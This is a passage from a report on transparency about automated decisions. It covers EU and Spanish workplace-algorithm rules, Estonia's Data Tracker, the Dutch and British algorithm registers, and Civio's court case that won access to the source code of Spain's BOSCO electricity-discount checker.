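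The directive is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR on account closures. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, with no exception for contracts or consent. The temporary suspensions that Uber's software used to impose for suspected fraud would therefore be illegal. The platform must give the worker written reasons and reply to any request for a review within two weeks. These rules cover self-employed people as well as employees.

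Two other provisions may help pooled tools. Workers can take the data from their work with them, including ratings, and can have the platform send it directly to a third party. That could replace the chatbots and screenshots, provided the files are easier to read than Guillaume's. In larger companies, workers' representatives can also have an expert examine the systems at the platform's expense. Guillaume's case suggests that expert help matters, since it took five people to read his records.

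Someone still has to check the information, because each platform writes its own description of how it assigns work. Workers can test that description only against records of what happened to many of them. The directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems on workers at least every two years, and to involve the workers' representatives.

### Spain's rule for every employer

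Spain applies similar duties beyond platforms. Since 2021, the law that made food delivery riders employees has also required all companies to tell works councils about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions. Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October 2026, also requires companies to inform each employee in writing.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* that a Spanish decree requires employers to disclose their use of automated systems. If those systems feed into decisions on matters such as pay, hours, tasks, promotion or dismissal, employers must also explain the systems' criteria and operating rules. This applies even if a manager makes the final decision, which avoids the problem Metikoš found in the Dutch judgments. For some other items in the decree, employers can refer to the law or a collective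 agreement, but they must explain algorithms concretely.

New employees must receive the information before they start work. Existing employees can request it, and the employer then has 30 working days to reply, so the first replies were due in the second half of November. The decree generally covers employment lasting more than four weeks. It doesn't cover self-employed drivers, who would have to rely on Spain's version of the Platform Work Directive.

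The decree requires an employer to explain its rules, but not how they produced a particular result. An employee who suspects the software wrongly recorded her as late would still have to request her data under the GDPR.

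## Government systems: Estonia's Data Tracker, algorithm registers and Spain's BOSCO

People can switch from one company to another, but they can't choose a different tax office. Government agencies can also demand data that people could refuse to give a company. States have begun to show people some of what happens to that data. Estonia lets people see which agencies have requested their records. The Netherlands and Britain publish lists of the algorithms that public bodies use, and in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity.

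### How the Data Tracker collects its entries

Estonian agencies keep separate databases and request data from one another through X-Road, an exchange system that has been running since 2001. For example, a clinic can check whether a patient has health insurance by sending her personal identification code to the Health Insurance Fund. According to NIIS, the institute that develops X-Road, the system's software logs each message in a way that stops the sender from denying it later. These logs resemble the tamper-evident logs that the Karlstad group designed for Data Track.

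People could not easily use these logs. According to NIIS, they had to write to every agency separately and might get one answer on paper and another by email, each with a different level of detail. The Data Tracker, which Estonia's Information System Authority launched in 2017, sends these requests for them. Users log in to the state portal, eesti.ee, and set filters for what they want to see. The portal then queries every connected database, each database searches its own log, and the portal combines the results in one list, according to *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum on a draft law.

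An entry in Estonia's Data Tracker shows who accessed the data, when and for what purpose, according to Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*. But *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a University of Tartu outline for a student project, lists some gaps in these records. People cannot see exactly which items of data an agency requested. They may not be able to tell whether an employee or an automatic process made the request, or why. If someone searches for a person's digital prescriptions and there are none, the tracker does not record the search.

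Before their entries appear, database owners must build their own connection to the tracker from a specification supplied by the Estonian Information System Authority, according to the authority's *Data tracker*. Only four agencies had done so in the tracker's early days, according to e-Estonia, the government's showcase for its digital services. X-Road handled almost 986 million requests in 2018. Joining is still voluntary, and Sepp and colleagues write that only a small share of databases have joined.

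### Queries that people could not explain

Maarja Kirss of the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate gave Plantera the example of a doctor who looks up a neighbour who is not her patient. If the neighbour checks the tracker, he will see that a clinic he has never visited opened his file, and he can complain. Fines are usually no more than €100. Kirss thinks officials are deterred mainly by knowing that people can see their queries. Nguyen and Mynatt relied on the same social pressure in their shared calendar, and it probably works here too, since the doctor will meet her neighbour again. But there is no count of the queries this has deterred, and it is unclear how many people check the tracker.

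The tracker also showed queries that software had sent automatically. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reports that people could find entries from doctors even though they had not had an appointment for some time. This happened because the systems of many institutions used only a broad query. ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, described the requests as illegal. At the time, a person who passed on data in this way would have risked a fine of €1,200, and a company €32,000.

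A list of who has looked up one person's data may not be enough to show that something is wrong. Every search in Estonia's land register leaves a record tied to the searcher, but an owner who sees an unfamiliar name beside her flat cannot tell how many other flats that person has looked up. In 2024 the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate reprimanded someone who had used software to run a very large number of searches in the register within a couple of days. The inspectorate had taken the view that a private person who looks up a single property is generally acting for personal purposes, which the GDPR does not cover, but the volume and automation made this case different.

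A Data Tracker list with no suspicious entries doesn't prove that nobody has looked at a person's data. ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reports that agencies sent banks tens of thousands of queries through a new "enforcement register" between January 2024 and February 2025, and that the data available included full account statements. The people concerned could not see these queries because the register passes them on without storing their contents. A bill submitted to Estonia's parliament would require agencies, with some exceptions, to connect to the Data Tracker before joining the register.

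### Making the tracker compulsory

A government draft law of July 2026, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus*, would require nearly every database on X-Road to join the Data Tracker from 1 January 2028. Databases that contain no Estonian identification codes and those set up under an international agreement would be exempt. The Information System Authority would check that the others had connected.

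People could see each entry for three years, or less if a database's rules set a shorter period. Sepp and colleagues chose three years because that is how long people have to claim compensation from the state. But the claim period starts when a person learns of the harm, and the entry's period starts much earlier, so the evidence could disappear before the person knows they need it.

Under the draft, the agency that requested the data supplies the entry, so an agency that wanted to hide a query would be responsible for reporting it. The agency that sent the data may add its own entry, but has to only if the data went to a private company. Both sides have logs of the exchange that an auditor could compare, and the draft would be stronger if it required that comparison.

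Two state bodies objected to an earlier outline of the plan, for opposite reasons. One, the finance ministry's IT centre (RmIT), wanted the tracker to cover more. In *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025), it argued that people should see when officials look up data about them, as well as the queries agencies send over X-Road. The July draft still describes the tracker as an overview of data exchange, so it might not show when an official browses her own agency's database.

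Statistics Estonia processes data on the whole population at once, and it warned in *Arvamus avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsuse osas* (2025) that this would produce thousands of entries that mean nothing to the people who read them. The concern is reasonable, but the portal could group such entries separately instead of leaving them out.

Even a complete tracker would not show how the data affected a decision. If a benefits office requests a woman's income from the tax authority and rejects her claim the next day, she will see the request, but not whether her income was the reason or whether software made the decision. Sepp and colleagues say the tracker is neither the only source of information nor a complete overview. They expect it to replace many formal requests, because people will know which agency to ask and about which query.

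### Lists of the algorithms in use

Algorithm registers let people find out which algorithms a government uses, so that they can ask about them. In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish such registers, each starting with only a handful of algorithms. Helsinki's list included chatbots that answered questions about city services, and Amsterdam's included software that helped find illegal holiday rentals. Entries described the data a system used, how it processed the data, what the city did to prevent discrimination, how people oversaw it and what risks remained. They also listed a contact at the city.

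The Dutch government opened a national Algorithm Register in December 2022. Each entry has a short description, a category such as "impactful algorithms", and a status such as "in use" or "in development". It also lists any impact assessment, a study of the harm the system might do. According to one entry, the Dutch health care inspectorate uses a decision tree to choose which new care providers to look at first.

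Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that the number of algorithm descriptions rose by 37%, from 1,034 in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026. Participating organisations increased by only 8%, from 471 to 507, so most of the growth probably came from organisations that had already joined. The average is still fewer than three descriptions per organisation, which seems low for bodies that include large cities and national agencies. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, named Amsterdam and the customs service as the leaders and called for registration to be compulsory for government organisations.

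Until it does, an algorithm may be missing because the organisation doesn't use one or because it hasn't listed it yet. New York's law on hiring software left job seekers with the same uncertainty. The Dutch health ministry told parliament that its organisations should publish at least one impactful algorithm by the end of 2025, if they had any, and the rest during 2026. Someone who looked up a health agency in January 2026 could therefore have found one entry and wrongly concluded that the agency used only one algorithm.

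The entries can also be incomplete. One Algorithm Register entry describes software that checks personal details when residents report a change to their municipality online. Its "impact assessment" field reads "Field not filled in." In the register's first months, organisations had correctly completed on average only 15% of the fields that called for a particular type of answer.

Britain began with a format for register entries. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard came out in November 2021, and trials with government bodies, police forces and regulators produced the first six reports, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. The standard, now compulsory for central government, covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

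Each British record has two tiers, a plain-language summary for the general public and a more detailed account for experts, as Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that the records cover the data used to train a model, the technology behind it, how the organisation manages risks and the role of trained staff. With two tiers, one account does not have to suit both kinds of reader, which was a difficulty in CK's case.

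British departments kept their promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools they had identified by March 2025. The promise did not cover the many public bodies that report to the departments. The total has since reached 125 records. The Dutch list is more than ten times as long, but it includes hundreds of municipalities, so the totals are weak evidence of which government uses more algorithms or is more open about them.

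Some algorithm registers don't depend on government agencies' cooperation. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), also covers registers run by universities and civil society groups. The Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez runs one of them, Algoritmos Públicos in Chile, which is the subject of a companion report (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024). A university can list systems that an agency would rather not mention, but it can describe only what it finds out about them.

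### Who reads the registers

There is little evidence on who reads these registers, and the number of entries does not measure readership. A person who has just been refused a benefit is unlikely to think of searching a national database for the software used in the decision. The refusal letter could include a link to the entry at little expense. Journalists and campaigners are more likely readers, since they can use a register to work out which documents to request.

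Algorithm registers have so far had their clearest effect inside government. To publish a list, ministries first had to find out which algorithms their own organisations used, and they need the same information to check whether those algorithms work. Some were still collecting it in 2025. The Dutch economic affairs ministry told the Tweede Kamer that its organisations would finish their inventories by the end of that year, and that it aimed to have an up-to-date register by March 2026.

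A register entry can accurately describe software that makes mistakes. In February 2026, Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* reported on faulty tools in the Dutch justice system. An entry stating that a tool estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's record would be true even if the calculation were wrong. Someone has to test the software or read its code to find that kind of error.

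### An eligibility checker that disagreed with the government

Spain's *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for households with low incomes and some others. BOSCO checks whether an applicant meets the conditions. Civio, a Spanish non-profit that combines journalism with campaigns for open government, built a web page that asked visitors about matters such as income and family, applied the published rules, and told them whether they were entitled to the discount.

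Civio could write a program that should always give the same answer as BOSCO without knowing anything about BOSCO, because the conditions are public and leave little room for judgment. When people told Civio that BOSCO had refused them although they appeared to qualify, either Civio's page was wrong, the applicant had made a mistake, the government's data about the applicant was wrong, or BOSCO had not followed the rules. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026), which campaigns for software that anyone may study and change, describes one such case, in which BOSCO automatically rejected a woman's application.

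Civio asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results and the source code, but the ministry did not reply. Civio then complained to Spain's freedom of information authority, which granted the request only in part, according to its case summary, *Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*. Civio received a functional analysis, which describes what the program is meant to do, and a set of use cases. Civio later showed that BOSCO was denying the discount to people who were entitled to it, but it still could not see the code.

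An invented example shows why Civio wanted the code as well as the description. Suppose the law grants a discount to every large family, whatever it earns, and to anyone else with an income of up to €1,000 a month. A programmer writes the check in four steps:

1. Look up the income, and refuse if there is no figure on file.
2. Grant the discount if the applicant has a large family.
3. Grant the discount if the income is €1,000 or less.
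4. Otherwise refuse.

| Applicant | The law | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Large family, €3,000 a month | Grants | Grants |
| Large family, no figure on file | Grants | Refuses |
| Single person, €800 a month | Grants | Grants |
| Single person, €1,500 a month | Refuses | Refuses |

The program gives the correct result for three of these applicants and the wrong result for one, because it runs the first step too early. A description such as "the program checks income and family size" fits both the law and the faulty program. A checker like Civio's reveals the fault only if a large family with no income on file applies, notices the contradiction and reports it. Someone who can read the code can immediately see the fault and that swapping the first two steps would fix it for large families.

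### Seven years of refusals

The freedom of information authority withheld BOSCO's code to protect intellectual property and, according to FSFE, personal data. The personal data argument is hard to follow, since a program's code normally contains rules, not the records of the people it checks. The intellectual property argument is generally stronger, because the law protects code as a written work. But companies keep their code secret mainly to stop competitors from copying it, and a ministry that checks applications for a discount has no competitors.

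In court, the government relied on a report from the National Cryptological Centre, the state's computer security agency. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the Centre claimed that anyone who knew the code could attack BOSCO's systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency, and reach the tax agency's data. The National Court accepted the report in 2024 and dismissed Civio's appeal, as a lower court had done.

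The security argument has some merit, because BOSCO exchanges data with other agencies and an attacker who can read its code may find weaknesses faster. But the weaknesses exist whether or not the code is public, and an outsider who reads it may report them. A ministry can also remove passwords and connection details before releasing code. Civio needed to see the part that decides who gets the discount, which can be separate from the part that connects to the tax agency.

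According to Civio's case file, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the freedom of information authority later gave notice that it did not oppose Civio. The Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to hear the case. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) explains that the court had to decide whether the government should release the source code of the program that decides who is eligible for the discount.

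### What the Supreme Court decided

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the source code. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), which introduces an English translation of the judgment, reports that the court required transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. The government can still object on grounds of national security or intellectual property, but it must show why these should outweigh the public's interest in a particular program. The Court of Justice took much the same approach to trade secrets in CK's case.

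The right in this case comes from freedom of information law, so Civio could ask about a program that had never assessed it, whereas CK could ask only about her own assessment. The judgment therefore helps organisations that want to check a system on everyone's behalf. The right also does not require that software alone make the decision, a condition that has limited drivers' and borrowers' rights under the GDPR.

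It is not clear whether Civio has the code yet. The last document in its case file is the ruling. In *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, Vink (2026) reported in August that Civio was preparing new requests based on the judgment, to challenge administrations that refuse to comply. Civio is prioritizing algorithms in the social security and public employment services. Digital Freedom Fund, which published the post and supports court cases on digital rights, expects Civio to map where administrations do not comply.

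Code is most useful for a program like BOSCO, which applies fixed rules. In a system trained on past cases, the code may only load a file of millions of numbers and multiply them by the applicant's data. The reasons for a refusal lie in those numbers and the data that produced them, so an organisation that received only the code would learn very little. An auditor would also need the trained model and a way to run test cases through it.

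### Following one refused application

Suppose Spain also had Estonia's tracker and a Dutch-style register, and Marta was refused the electricity discount. In the tracker she could see that the ministry had requested her income from the tax agency on the day she applied. In the register she could read that software checks applications and find out whom to contact. Neither would show her why she was refused, and the software's code would not help her directly unless she can program.

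| | One applicant | Everyone the program refused | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | Shows which agency requested her data, so she can question it | Reveals a pattern if people compare entries | Can be compared with the logs at both agencies |
| Register entry | Shows that software is involved and whom to ask | Gives them a reason to look for one another | Provides a list of systems to inspect |
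| Source code | Useful only with an expert's help | One fault in the code can explain many refusals | Allows tests of every rule, if the code matches the version in use |

Applicants as a group gain most from access to BOSCO's code. If an expert found that BOSCO refused everyone in Marta's situation, a campaign could ask the ministry to review all those cases, including those of people who had never complained. If one applicant won in court, the ministry might correct only her file.

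An auditor needs more than the published code. The ministry might have changed the program since Marta applied, so the auditor has to know which version ran that day. The auditor also has to check the data, since even correct code would wrongly refuse Marta if the tax agency had recorded another person's income under her name. Marta could find that mistake herself, because the tracker would have told her which agency to ask for a copy of her data.
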